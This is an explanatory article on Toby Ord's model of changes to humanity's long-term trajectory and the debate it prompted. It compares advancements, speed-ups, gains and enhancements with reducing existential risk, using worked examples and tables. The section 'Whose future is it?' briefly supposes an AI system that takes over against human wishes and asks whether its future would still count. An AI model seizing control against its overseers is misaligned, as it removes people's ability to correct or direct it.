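# Toby Ord's four ways to change humanity's long-term trajectory, compared with reducing existential risk

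## How does Ord put a value on humanity's future and on reducing existential risk?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is among today's most important moral tasks. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it in *Essays on Longtermism* as taking seriously the idea that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. Climate policy, by comparison, usually covers decades or a century.

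Longtermists have mostly concentrated on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe, such as extinction or unrecoverable collapse, that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that they do so because such a catastrophe could happen in our own time, it would rule out any later recovery, and people acting together could prevent it. Work to prevent a near-term event can therefore have an expected value proportional to the value of the whole future. People might also have a lasting effect by bringing progress forward, or by improving humanity's values before those values become permanent. To compare these options with preventing catastrophe, Ord needs a common measure.

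Ord posted the chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, on 17 July 2023. Oxford University Press published it in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. On 15 September 2025, Ord summarised it again for forum readers in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). There he repeated his 2023 conclusions word for word, and the only difference he mentions in the official version is its low-resolution diagrams.

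The idea has several precursors. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) recounts Nick Bostrom's (2003) argument that total utilitarianism implies maximising the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Bostrom also compared making progress earlier with reducing existential risk. Nick Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory, which he pictured as a path through a many-dimensional space. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled the effect of earlier progress much as Ord does, but for the growth of a social movement. Seth Baum and colleagues (2019) plotted a single quantity, such as technological capacity, to distinguish scenarios like stagnation and collapse. Ord also plots a single quantity, but he plots value itself, so he can add it up over time.

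### The future as an area

Ord draws a graph with time along the bottom and, on the vertical axis, the value humanity is realising at each moment. For a classical utilitarian the height of the curve would be all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. His notation is short:

- v(t) is the instantaneous value of humanity at time t. The whole curve is humanity's trajectory.
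- v0 is the instantaneous value now, and vτ the instantaneous value at the very end.
- τ is the duration of humanity's future, in years.
- v̄ is the average instantaneous value from now until τ.

The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve from the present to τ, or the integral of v(t) over that period. This area equals the curve's average height, v̄, times its width, τ, so V = v̄τ. The value of an action is the area under the curve with the action minus the area without it. Ord compares the method to supply and demand diagrams, which economists rarely draw to scale but which still show how an effect grows as some quantity changes.

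In the same notation, the coming century is worth about 100v0, so the future is worth (v̄/v0) × (τ/100) times as much. The first factor is how many times more valuable an average future century is than ours, and the second is the number of centuries. If humanity lasts another million years, the lifespan of a typical species, at an average value ten times today's, the future is worth 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 present centuries. Ord thinks each factor could well be a billion or more. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and other stars could support our descendants for at least a thousand times longer. He regards duration as the less controversial factor, since people disagree about how much a larger civilisation matters.

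### What the model assumes

Ord's approach depends mainly on the assumptions that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up, and that each contribution to value belongs to a particular time.

A fair number of theories in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people, satisfy both conditions. They include the total view; the critical-level view, on which a new life adds value only above some threshold of wellbeing; some person-affecting views; theories on which extra people alive at the same time add less and less value; and a version of the average view that takes the average at each moment and then adds up the moments. The more familiar average view, which averages over everyone who will ever live, does not satisfy them. On that view, a good life in the year 3000 raises the average if people in other centuries fare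 worse and lowers it if they fare better, so no fixed amount of value belongs to the year 3000. The same problem rules out views on which extra lives count for less as the number of people who ever live grows. Ord's measure covers only value, and he leaves any moral rules that nobody may break to be weighed separately.

Ord applies no pure time discount, so a unit of value counts the same whenever it occurs. Economists discount money partly because later recipients tend to be richer and gain less from each dollar, but that reason does not apply to value itself. Some also discount because people prefer benefits sooner. Ord replies that experiments find people roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, and that most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. The chance that humanity dies out before a benefit arrives is a better reason to discount, but he would rather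 model that chance explicitly than include it in a discount rate.

Without discounting, an endless future could have infinite value, so Ord considers only futures of finite length. But he notes that a set of futures that are each finite can still have infinite expected value if the chance of surviving falls slowly enough. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson regard the problems that infinite effects create for longtermism as substantial and unresolved.

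A more basic objection is that futures may not lie on one scale. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" can run in a circle. For example, two billion very good lives may seem better than one billion slightly better lives, and three billion somewhat less good lives may seem better than the two billion, yet the one billion may still seem better than the three billion. Areas cannot form such a circle, because if a second area is larger than a first and a third is larger than the second, the third is also larger than the first. Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Ord requires value to be roughly quantifiable, which allows for imprecision but not for circles. The objection matters less for two actions that improve the same future in similar ways than for cases where one action makes future people more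 likely to exist and the other makes their lives better, which include some of the comparisons Ord most wants to make.

### The benchmark for existential risk

To value a reduction in existential risk, Ord places all the near-term risk at a single moment, the present. Humanity gets through with probability p and goes on to a future worth V, or it fails and gets nothing. The expected value is pV. An action that multiplies the chance of survival by a survival factor γp raises this to γp × pV, a gain of p(γp – 1)V. Ord leaves out the p at the front and writes:

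δV = (γp – 1)v̄τ

In Ord's example, the existential risk is 20%, and an action raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. Then γp = 81/80 = 1.0125, so the action is worth 1.25% of the entire future. For the million-year future above, that is 1,250 present centuries.

Leaving out p, the chance that humanity survives, doesn't affect comparisons, because the other options also need humanity to survive. For example, an action that would make every future year 1% better is worth 0.01V if humanity survives, or 0.008V in expectation given an 80% chance of survival. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0125V by Ord's formula and 0.01V in expectation, so it is 1.25 times as good either way. Leaving out p does affect absolute figures, since one percentage point of survival should be worth 1% of V. Multiplying by p reduces the 1,250 centuries to 1,000.

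Ord treats existential risk as if it all occurred at a single moment, though real risk is spread over decades. He considers this fairly accurate as long as "our time" is less than 1% of τ, because the value humanity realises before the catastrophe is then a small fraction of the total. For a million-year future, "our time" could last up to 10,000 years.

Ord also sets the value after a catastrophe at zero. William MacAskill, in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's post, objects that this conflates existential risk with extinction risk. He points out that humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe and live on, so a 20% existential risk does not mean an 80% chance of survival. Ord answered that he meant the chance of surviving with our potential intact. He estimates that at most about a tenth of V could remain after an existential catastrophe, in which case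 the true benefit of prevention is only 10% smaller. More generally, if a share k of the value remains, the formula must be multiplied by 1 – k. This correction is small when k is between zero and a tenth, but large if the catastrophe leads to a future full of suffering, where k is negative and could be far below zero. Ord accepts that such futures are a challenge for the model as it stands.

### If the risk never falls

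The formula makes risk reduction look enormously valuable because V is enormous. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, questions whether someone who believes that existential risk is high is entitled to so large a V. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord himself. Each century is worth the same amount v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 – r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

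v(1 – r) + v(1 – r)² + v(1 – r)³ + … = v(1 – r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is nearly a thousand.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 – f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 – r)/r for later centuries, which adds up to v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. In Ord's example, the risk falls from 20% to 19%, so f = 0.05 and the action is worth a twentieth of v.

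Ord's formula gives the same answer. Under constant risk, γp – 1 equals fr/(1 – r), and multiplying that by an expected future value of v(1 – r)/r gives fv. So Thorstad's argument applies to the number people put into the formula, not to the formula itself. The table applies several of his models to the same cut in risk, from 20% to 19%, and includes Ord's simplification for comparison.

| Risk and value over time | Worth of the cut, in present centuries |
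|---|---|
| Risk stays at 20%; every century has equal value | 0.05 |
| Risk stays at 20%; value grows in proportion to time | 0.25 |
| Risk stays at 20%; value grows with the square of time | 2.25 |
| Risk is 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1%; equal value | 1.4 |
| Risk is 20% for two centuries, then 0.1%; equal value | 8 |
| Risk is 20% for two centuries, then 0.01%; equal value | 80 |
| All risk is in the present, then a certain million years; equal value | 100 |

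Growth in value helps, but a fall in risk helps far more, and that fall has to come soon. For humanity to expect a million years at a constant level of risk, that risk must be about 0.01% per century, or one two-thousandth of 20%. τ can therefore be long despite a high present risk only if a short dangerous period is followed by lasting safety, which Thorstad calls the time of perils.

Ord holds something like this view. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and he hopes that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. If risk is high because technology has become so destructive, he argues, more powerful technology could just as well push it higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety until risk dwindles. Thorstad considers this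 argument among the best available, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry more about risks from technology. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period.

None of this proves that risk will stay high, and a constant 20% risk for thousands of years is also a strong assumption. But the size of Ord's benchmark depends on a forecast about later centuries that his formula does not include. He leaves that forecast to an extension of the model, which would give each possible future a curve showing the chance of survival over time.

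### Whose future is it?

MacAskill also objected that the curve measures the value of "humanity", which he finds vague. The word covers *Homo sapiens*, but it is unclear whether it also covers species that evolve from us, uploaded human minds, or AI systems, whether or not they are aligned with human aims. Ord replied that he uses the word broadly, to include any worthy successors. His working assumption was that they must be able both to steer the future towards what matters and to matter in themselves. This would include some AI successors, but it leaves unclear whether to include an AI system that takes over against our wishes and still produces something of value.

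MacAskill's other worry would change the numbers more. If humanity died out, another species on Earth might develop technology, or an alien civilisation might settle the stars we would have settled. He suggested that one could reasonably give each of these a 90% chance and expect the replacement to be about as valuable as we would have been. With even one of these 90% chances, extinction would lose only a tenth of V in expectation, so the benchmark would be a tenth as large. Ord replied that he meant the curve to cover the consequences of what is in our control, not all the value in the universe. It therefore leaves out alien civilisations and later species on Earth, though our effects on them should count.

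That is a sensible boundary, but the number still matters. If our survival keeps another civilisation from using the same stars, that is one of our effects, and by Ord's own rule it has to be subtracted. How much to subtract depends largely on whether other civilisations exist, and Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we could affect.

A similar question applies to animals. A forum reader asked why the trajectory should be humanity's and not that of all sentient beings. Ord said he certainly wants moral choices to take account of animal wellbeing, and suggested that the curve could show humanity's effects on the value of all beings. It might then no longer drop to zero when humans die out, which would make the analysis harder. In Tremlett's thread, Heather Browning summarises a chapter she wrote with Walter Veit for the same book. She writes that people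 kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever lived, and that animals' interests are likely to dominate the calculation unless we give their welfare implausibly little weight. Many of those animals suffer a great deal during their lives. If that continued on a large enough scale, V could be negative, and under Ord's formula a better chance of human survival would then be a loss.

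## What are advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements, and what is each worth?

Ord's four changes are the simplest ways to shift or stretch a curve. An advancement slides the future part of the trajectory to the left, so that everything happens earlier, and a speed-up compresses it in the same direction. A gain lifts the curve by a fixed amount, and an enhancement stretches it upwards. If v*(t) is the trajectory after the change, one formula covers all four:

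v*(t) = γv v(γt t + δt) + δv

The δs are amounts to add and the γs are factors to multiply by. To isolate one change, Ord varies its parameter and sets every other δ to 0 and every other γ to 1. He picked these four changes because their value can be roughly estimated without knowing the shape of the future. He assumes that each change is small compared with the whole future, though it may be very large by today's standards, and he expects real actions to be messier than any of the four.

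The following example, which is this reference's and not Ord's, puts numbers on each change. Value rises in a straight line from 1 unit a year today to 100 units a year in 10,000 years, then stays at 100 until humanity ends in year 1,000,000. The rise contributes 505,000 units (10,000 years at an average of 50.5) and the plateau contributes 99 million. V is therefore about 99.5 million, and v̄ is about 99.5.

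### Advancements

An advancement brings the whole future forward by a fixed time δt:

v*(t) = v(t + δt)

With a one-year advancement, humanity reaches in 2099 what it would otherwise have reached in 2100, and it stays a year ahead from then on. Ord has in mind a burst of progress of every kind at once, including scientific, technological, social and moral progress. To value it, he divides the area under the original curve into three pieces:

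- A is the value of the next δt years.
- B is the value of everything after that, up to the original end at τ.
- C is the value of the δt years after τ, which humanity would have had if it had not ended.

Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B. With it, humanity skips A and gets B sooner. What comes after B depends on why humanity ends. An exogenous end time is a date that progress cannot move, such as the Sun burning out. In that case humanity has δt years to spare at the end, and C fills them. The future is now worth B + C, so the advancement is worth C – A. Both pieces are narrow strips of width δt. A is about v0 high and C is about vτ high, which gives:

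δV ≈ (vτ – v0)δt

An endogenous end time comes sooner when progress comes sooner. For example, humanity might invent a technology that destroys it shortly afterwards. Everything then moves forward by δt, including the end, so humanity gets B but never gets C:

δV ≈ –v0δt

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

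In the example, a one-year advancement is worth about +99 if the end date is fixed and about –1 if the end comes a year sooner. Ord calculates that if value changes by less than 5% a year, treating the strips as rectangles gives estimates of A and C that are within 5% for advancements of up to a year.

Being one year ahead for a million years is worth only 99 units, about as much as one year of the plateau. The lead makes each year of the 10,000-year rise 0.0099 units better, which adds up to 99. It makes no difference from the start of the plateau until the end, so the formula contains no τ.

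Ord thinks that even a one-year advancement would be very hard to achieve, and might take something like the entire effort of everyone alive for a year. He considers advancements of a few days more realistic. A delay is the opposite of an advancement and has a negative δt. Delays are bad in almost exactly the cases where advancements are good.

A temporary advancement is worth about (ve – v0)δt, where ve is the value at the time humanity returns to its original trajectory. In the example, a one-year lead that disappears in year 5,000 is worth 49.5, half as much as a permanent one. Such a lead is worth most if it ends when value is at its peak. This could happen if an advancement helped humanity reach its full size sooner without also bringing forward its long decline as the stars burn out. A temporary advancement's value doesn't depend on whether the end time is exogenous or endogenous.

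### Speed-ups

A speed-up makes everything happen faster by a factor γt:

v*(t) = v(γt t)

With a 1% speed-up, γt is 1.01. Humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead keeps growing, whereas the lead from an advancement stays the same. In his summary for Tremlett's thread, Ord notes that people often confuse the two and usually have an advancement in mind. A short burst of faster progress that leaves humanity a year ahead is an advancement, because the pace then returns to normal.

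Suppose first that the end date is fixed. The whole original future now fits into τ/γt years, still at an average value of v̄. This leaves (1 – 1/γt)τ extra years, which humanity spends at about its final level, vτ. The speed-up is worth the difference between those extra years at the final level and the same number of years at the average level:

δV ≈ (vτ – v̄)(1 – 1/γt)τ

This is positive only if the final level is above the average. If the end comes sooner as well, there are no extra years. Humanity passes through all the same levels of value but spends less time at each, and the future loses that much time at its average value:

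δV = –v̄(1 – 1/γt)τ

In the example, a 0.1% speed-up takes humanity through its original trajectory 999 years sooner. If the end date is fixed, humanity still has those 999 years, each worth 100 units instead of the average of 99.505, so the speed-up adds about 495 units. If the end also comes 999 years sooner, humanity loses that many years of average value, or about 99,400 units.

Ord's historical candidates for speed-ups are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, each of which seems to have made progress much faster. Both were far larger than the small changes his formulas describe. A 1% speed-up would be impossible to pick out in the historical record, but if a new one arrived at regular intervals, each would multiply the pace set by the one before, and growth would become exponential. Some of humanity's past exponential growth may have come from this. Ord calls this argument more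 suggestive than proven, since it is unclear whether value itself, as opposed to things like population, has grown exponentially. A slow-down, the opposite of a speed-up, could come from an event that holds progress back or from a decision not to develop something that would have made progress faster.

### Gains

A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every future time:

v*(t) = v(t) + δv

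It adds δv units a year for τ years, so:

δV = δv τ

In the example, a gain of 0.01 units a year is worth 10,000.

Real gains are harder to find than the simple formula makes it seem, because most improvements to people's lives are worth more when there are more people. Ord suggests a few exceptions. One is a fixed improvement in the lives of everyone on Earth, even if many more people come to live elsewhere. Another is a permanent percentage rise in incomes, if wellbeing depends on the logarithm of income, because a 10% rise then adds the same amount of wellbeing to a rich life as to a poor one. Saving a species, an ecosystem or a work of art could also be a gain, if such things have value in themselves and are worth more the longer they last.

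MacAskill doubts that gains matter much in the long term, but he adds historical records and natural landmarks, such as the giant Martian volcano Olympus Mons, as possible examples. He also considers pandas, which one future person in a billion might pay a dollar to see. That benefit grows with the population, so he thinks it is probably an enhancement, but any value the species' survival has in itself could be a true gain.

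Ord agreed, but thought it plausible rather than certain that a masterpiece that lasts twice as long is twice as valuable. He also noted that even a well-preserved site might crumble long before the end of a future that outlasts the Sun, so preserving it might act like a gain only if humanity's future is fairly short.

The opposite of a gain is a loss. MacAskill's example is a solar system destroyed in a war between two parts of a future interstellar civilisation.

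### Enhancements

An enhancement raises the curve by the same proportion at every future time:

v*(t) = γv v(t)

The whole area grows by the same factor, so:

δV = (γv – 1)v̄τ

In the example, a 0.01% enhancement is worth about 9,950. The formula is the same as for reducing existential risk, with γv in place of the survival factor γp.

Ord's candidates for enhancements include lasting improvements to health, technology, prosperity or social institutions that make everyone's life better by some modest percentage. A larger population at every future time would also count, on theories that value extra people. A better understanding of morality, or a stronger motivation to act on it, would count if it led people to produce better outcomes in general. The opposite of an enhancement is a diminution, for which γv is less than 1.

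Gains and enhancements can look similar, but they differ if V is negative, as it would be if humanity's future contained more suffering than happiness. A gain would still add value, while an enhancement would multiply V and so make the future worse.

### What a longer future changes

The table shows what happens to each value in the example if the plateau continues until year 2,000,000.

| Change | Worth if humanity ends in year 1,000,000 | Worth if humanity ends in year 2,000,000 |
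|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, fixed end date | +99 | +99 |
| One-year advancement, end comes sooner | –1 | –1 |
| 0.1% speed-up, fixed end date | +495 | +495 |
| 0.1% speed-up, end comes sooner | –99,400 | –199,300 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | +10,000 | +20,000 |
| Enhancement of 0.01% | +9,950 | +19,950 |

If the plateau were instead twice as high, the gain would still be worth 10,000, but the enhancement and the two changes with a fixed end date would roughly double in value. The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, and a 0.01% enhancement may be much harder to achieve than a one-year advancement, so the table does not show that the enhancement is a better goal.

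Ord compares different kinds of change by converting them into percentages. With a fixed end date, an advancement is worth more than a gain if δt is a larger share of humanity's duration than δv is of the gap between present and final value. In this example, one year is a millionth of the duration, and 0.01 is about one part in 9,900 of the 99-unit gap, so the gain is worth about 100 times as much. An enhancement is worth more than a gain if it raises value by a larger percentage than δv is of v̄. Duration doesn't change this comparison because it affects both values equally.

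The row for a speed-up with a fixed end date does not fit Ord's conclusion. Both the conclusion and his summary for Tremlett's thread group speed-ups with enhancements and existential risk reduction as changes whose value grows with both the height and the duration of the future. His formula multiplies τ by vτ – v̄, and on a plateau that difference shrinks as τ grows. The product is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height. In the example, this is the triangle above the rise, whose area is 495,000 however long the plateau lasts.

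Ord's statement does hold if value keeps rising for a large part of humanity's future. If value rose in a straight line from 1 to 100 over the whole million years, the same speed-up would be worth about 49,450, or 100 times as much.

### Can anyone speed up the whole future?

MacAskill raised a related objection when Ord posted the chapter. He could not see what action would speed up the entire future, unless that future is short, perhaps 1,000 years. He thinks it more natural to expect that value will either plateau or reach a hard limit on its growth rate, such as how quickly people can settle the stars. An apparent speed-up would then turn out to be an advancement.

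In the example, a 0.1% speed-up brings the plateau forward by ten years, and from then on it makes no difference until the end. An immediate ten-year advancement would bring the plateau forward by the same amount. It would be worth about 990, twice as much as the speed-up, because humanity would be ten years ahead from the start instead of building up that lead over 10,000 years.

Ord replied that a change like this is still a speed-up, but affects only the value humanity achieves before the plateau. That could be a lot of value if the plateau begins more than 1% of the way through humanity's future. If it begins earlier, the speed-up isn't worth much, which he regards as a useful result of the framework. This part of the dispute is mostly about what to call the change, since its value is the same under either name.

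The other possibility, a hard limit on growth, is more of a problem for speed-ups. Ord suggests that value might grow with the cube of time as humanity spreads through space. The average level would then be about a quarter of the final level, so the value of a speed-up would grow with both height and duration. But the pace would then depend on how fast people can travel, and general progress in science or society would no longer increase it. Ord's example is an increase in travel speed from 75% to 76% of the speed of light. He admits it is hard to see how anything people do now could cause that, or why later people, for whom travel speed would matter most, would not do it themselves. He does not consider speed-ups a promising goal, though he knows of no decisive argument against them.

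MacAskill also questions whether a speed-up that brings the end forward has a large negative value. A future civilisation might first collect a fixed stock of resources and turn them into value much later, when it can use energy more efficiently. Going through the same history faster would then lose no value, because the stock would be just as large. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote and said a "tweak" to the framework could handle it, but he later accepted that a tweak might not be enough.

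### Would it have happened anyway?

All the values in the table assume that the change is contingent, meaning that it would never have happened without the action in question. Few real changes clearly pass this test. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution probably does not. People developed farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so if one group had not started, others would have. An action that made farming start sooner would have been an advancement, even though farming sped up progress. Scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would ever have happened if it had not begun as it did. The phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, may be a better example of a contingent speed-up.

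Suppose someone in the example introduces a new way of organising research that speeds up progress by 0.1%, but others would have introduced it 50 years later. After those 50 years humanity is about 18 days ahead, and the lead stops growing. With a fixed end date, the action is worth about 5 units, compared with 495 if no one else would have introduced it.

Scientific discoveries raise the same problem for gains. If a discovery adds 0.01 units a year but someone else would have made it 20 years later, the first discoverer directly adds only 0.2 units, instead of 10,000. The discovery may also let other discoveries follow sooner, in which case it may act as an advancement. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of Thomas Edison, who certainly brought an invention forward but may have had no lasting effect by doing so.

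Saving something irreplaceable or preventing an existential catastrophe passes the contingency test more easily, because nobody could reverse the loss later. Ord considers contingency a serious problem for many proposed enhancements, since later generations could make the same improvements. The main reply is that values or institutions might become permanent before later generations make those improvements. *Beyond Existential Risk* also uses this reply against the claim that all other effects fade.

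A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Ord planned to test the framework against evidence. The reader argued that when researchers can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as in global health, the benefits fade to nothing within a few years, decades or at most centuries. Ord answered that most interventions don't have permanent effects and aren't meant to, but some changes clearly last. For example, nobody had electrical appliances before the 19th century, and people may now have them for as long as humanity exists.

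Ord accepted that if James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetism, had not made his discoveries, someone else probably would have made them later. But the discoveries that built on them would have come later too. He therefore doubts that Maxwell's effect will disappear until people have discovered practically everything that follows from electromagnetism, though it could shrink over time. In a later exchange, he said he would expect lasting effects mainly from work that advances many fields at once, or the frontier of a field that others depend on, and would be surprised to find them in health programmes. The critic still thought a permanent advancement was so unlikely and untestable that the idea had no practical use in setting priorities.

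Researchers have not followed any modern intervention for centuries, so existing measurements cannot show whether an effect lasts that long. Ord has no measurements of permanent effects either, and he said he would like to see more research on the question. In the example, if the effects fade after a century, a one-year advancement is worth 1 unit instead of 99, and a gain of 0.01 units a year is worth 1 unit instead of 10,000.

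## Can faster progress be worth as much as reducing existential risk?

If humanity's end date is fixed, an advancement is worth more than a reduction in existential risk when

(vτ – v0)δt > (γp – 1)v̄τ

Dividing both sides by v̄τ gives:

(δt/τ) × (vτ – v0)/v̄ > γp – 1

If humanity spends most of its future on a high plateau, the final level is close to the average and far above today's, so (vτ – v0)/v̄ is about 1. Ord then compares the share of humanity's duration that the advancement covers with the percentage by which an action raises the chance of survival. In a million-year future, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by a millionth of its current value, such as from 80% to 80.00008%. In a billion-year future, it is worth about as much as a rise a thousand times smaller.

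An advancement could still be worth more than reducing existential risk, but only if humanity's final level of value were extremely far above its average. For a one-year advancement to match a rise in survival from 80% to 81% in a million-year future, vτ – v0 would have to be 12,500 times v̄. If value grew with the cube of time, the difference would be about 4 times v̄.

Ord thinks raising the chance of survival by one in a million is much easier than advancing progress by a year. He explained to a reader that being a year ahead overall means being a year ahead in social, political and moral progress as well as in science and technology. So many people contribute to this progress that a small group could hardly advance it by a year, even over a lifetime. Existential risk gets far less attention, and he guessed that small groups had already reduced it by 0.0001%. Nobody can observe a change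 that small, so his guess relies on a judgement about how neglected the field is.

Another reader suggested that AI might be an exception, because advanced AI could greatly shorten the time to every later milestone. That would make most earlier efforts to advance progress pointless unless they were about AI. Ord agreed that advancing AI might advance roughly everything, but still thought it would be easier to reduce risk by 0.0001% than to bring AI forward by a year, especially without adding more risk than the progress was worth. By his formula, in a million-year future with a long plateau, bringing AI forward by a year does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of survival by more than about one part in a million.

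The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier argued that progress has little effect on very long-term outcomes, because he expects quality of life to level off eventually. Ord replied that an advancement can still be extremely valuable, because if humanity has spread to billions of billions of worlds, one more year at that level is worth a great deal. He does see a plateau as a reason to think that existential risk matters more than progress.

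### If value keeps growing exponentially

The comparison changes if value grows by a constant percentage each year until humanity ends. At 2% growth, being a year ahead makes every future year 2% better. The advancement then acts as an enhancement and is worth 2% of V, however long humanity lasts. That is more than the 1.25% that Ord's formula gives for raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81%.

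Ord doubts that value can grow like this for very long. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, it would be about 10^86 times today's level. Physical limits suggest that growth would be closer to cubic.

MacAskill pointed out that the probability of endless exponential growth is still above zero, and that such a future would contain vastly more value than any other. Most of the future's expected value might therefore come from this possibility, which would make advancements competitive with reducing existential risk. He said he hates this argument, which is an example of fanaticism (basing decisions on extremely small probabilities of enormous value). But he thinks it shows that longtermists must make hard choices about which possibilities to ignore, even if they consider only finite amounts of value.

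Ord answered that the tiny probability still counts against advancements, but it reduces the value of survival as much as it reduces the value of the advancement, so it cancels out. In the previous section's worked example, V is about 10^8 units. If value instead grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, the total would be more than 10^87 units, and even a one-in-10^50 chance of this would be worth more than 10^37 units. Nearly all the expected value of surviving would then come from the same unlikely future as the value of the advancement.

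Ord was more troubled by faster-than-exponential growth. He accepted that the size of its benefit could more than make up for its improbability, and compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in exchange for your wallet. He was not inclined to focus on such outcomes, but admitted that he had no principled reason not to.

### What does it cost to settle space later?

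If humanity eventually settles space, delay also reduces how much of it people can reach, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach. In Ord's model, the reachable distance is 16.7 billion light years, and leaving a year later shortens it by about one light year. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, the share of stars lost is about 3 divided by 16.7 billion, which Ord rounds to 1 part in 5 billion. If it also matters when people arrive at each star, for instance because they live off its light, the 3 becomes a 4. Leaving a year sooner is therefore worth about as much as a one-in-5-billion reduction in existential risk, and Ord thinks it sounds a lot harder to achieve.

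MacAskill argued that delay could lose us much more if alien civilisations are expanding too. He calculated that if we meet them in about a billion years, each year of delay loses about a millionth of the resources we could have reached. Ord got a smaller number from a model in which civilisations expand at a constant speed and keep whatever they reach first. In this model, a year's delay loses about 3f/D of those resources, where f is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light and D is the average distance between civilisations in light years. At nearly the speed of light and a distance of a billion light years, the loss is 1 part in 300 million. For it to be a millionth at that speed, civilisations would have to be only about 3 million light years apart. Ord said this was a quick calculation and that he could be overlooking something.

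MacAskill also thought Ord was considering only small delays. A collapse to pre-industrial technology might set humanity back by thousands of years, and long-term stagnation by hundreds or thousands. Humanity might also choose to spend a thousand years on a "Long Reflection", working out what it values before settling space.

| Assumption | Loss from a one-year delay | Loss from a thousand-year delay |
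|---|---|---|
| Only cosmic expansion matters (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 million |
| Civilisations a billion light years apart (Ord) | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 300,000 |
| Aliens compete for resources (MacAskill) | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

MacAskill considers the 0.1% loss he attributes to a thousand-year delay much smaller than the loss from human-made existential risks, though larger than the loss from natural ones. Even on his figure, a thousand-year reflection would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival from 80% to just over 80.08%. The loss from delay would be smaller still if the aliens made good use of what we failed to reach.

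### Does progress bring the end closer?

These comparisons assume that progress doesn't change when humanity ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that without this assumption, it is unclear whether advancing progress is good at all. An asteroid impact would happen on the same date whatever we did, but progress could bring forward a nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources, or a slow decline into bureaucracy and decadence. If advancing progress by a year also brings the end forward by a year, the net effect is that humanity loses a year of value at today's level.

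Ord argues that historians' evidence of how much progress has improved people's lives cannot show whether progress is good overall, because the same progress may also have been shortening our future. He stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He thinks economists have missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme whose debts never come due. Discounting future value also hides the problem, since it gives the last generations almost no weight.

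Uncertainty about the end date helps the case for progress. If there is a probability q that the end date is fixed, the expected value of a one-year advancement is

q(vτ – v0) – (1 – q)v0 = qvτ – v0

This is positive when q is greater than v0/vτ. In Ord's example, the final years are 10 times as good as present ones, so a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough to break even. He calls this a promising way to rescue the expected value of progress, but it does little to help progress compete with risk reduction. In the worked example, the final years are 100 times as good as today's, and a 10% chance of a fixed end date makes a one-year advancement worth 9 units, or about one 11-millionth of V.

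On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader questioned whether the present has positive value. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and progress will eventually end factory farming, then skipping a year of the present is a benefit even if humanity ends a year sooner. Ord said this could well be correct, though it differs greatly from the usual case for progress. The reader admitted that progress might also increase demand for factory farming by making people richer and more numerous.

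A second reader described an argument that without continued progress, institutions decay and populations shrink, leaving societies more vulnerable to both natural disasters and their own weapons. The reader did not find the argument convincing overall, but no longer thought the opposite case was decisive. At most, the argument shows that progress is better than stagnation, which Ord's paper doesn't dispute. Ord also considers a version in which the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3–5% a year. That would be a reason to speed up growth from 2%, but perhaps not from 5%.

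### Can progress carry humanity past the danger?

The discussion so far has treated humanity's end as a single date. A survival curve instead shows the chance that humanity still exists at each future time, and a hazard curve shows the risk that it ends in each year, given that it has lasted until then. An advancement could leave the survival curve unchanged, as with a fixed end date, or shift it earlier, as with an end date that progress brings closer. Ord also describes a third possibility, in which the hazard curve shifts earlier.

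Suppose that in the worked example the coming year carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, and there is no other risk until humanity ends around year 1,000,000. The three possibilities give very different values for a one-year advancement:

| Effect of the advancement | What happens to the coming year's risk | Worth in units |
|---|---|---|
| Survival curve stays fixed | Humanity still faces it | +99 |
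| Survival curve moves a year earlier | Humanity faces it immediately | –1 |
| Hazard curve moves a year earlier | Humanity skips it | +99,500 |

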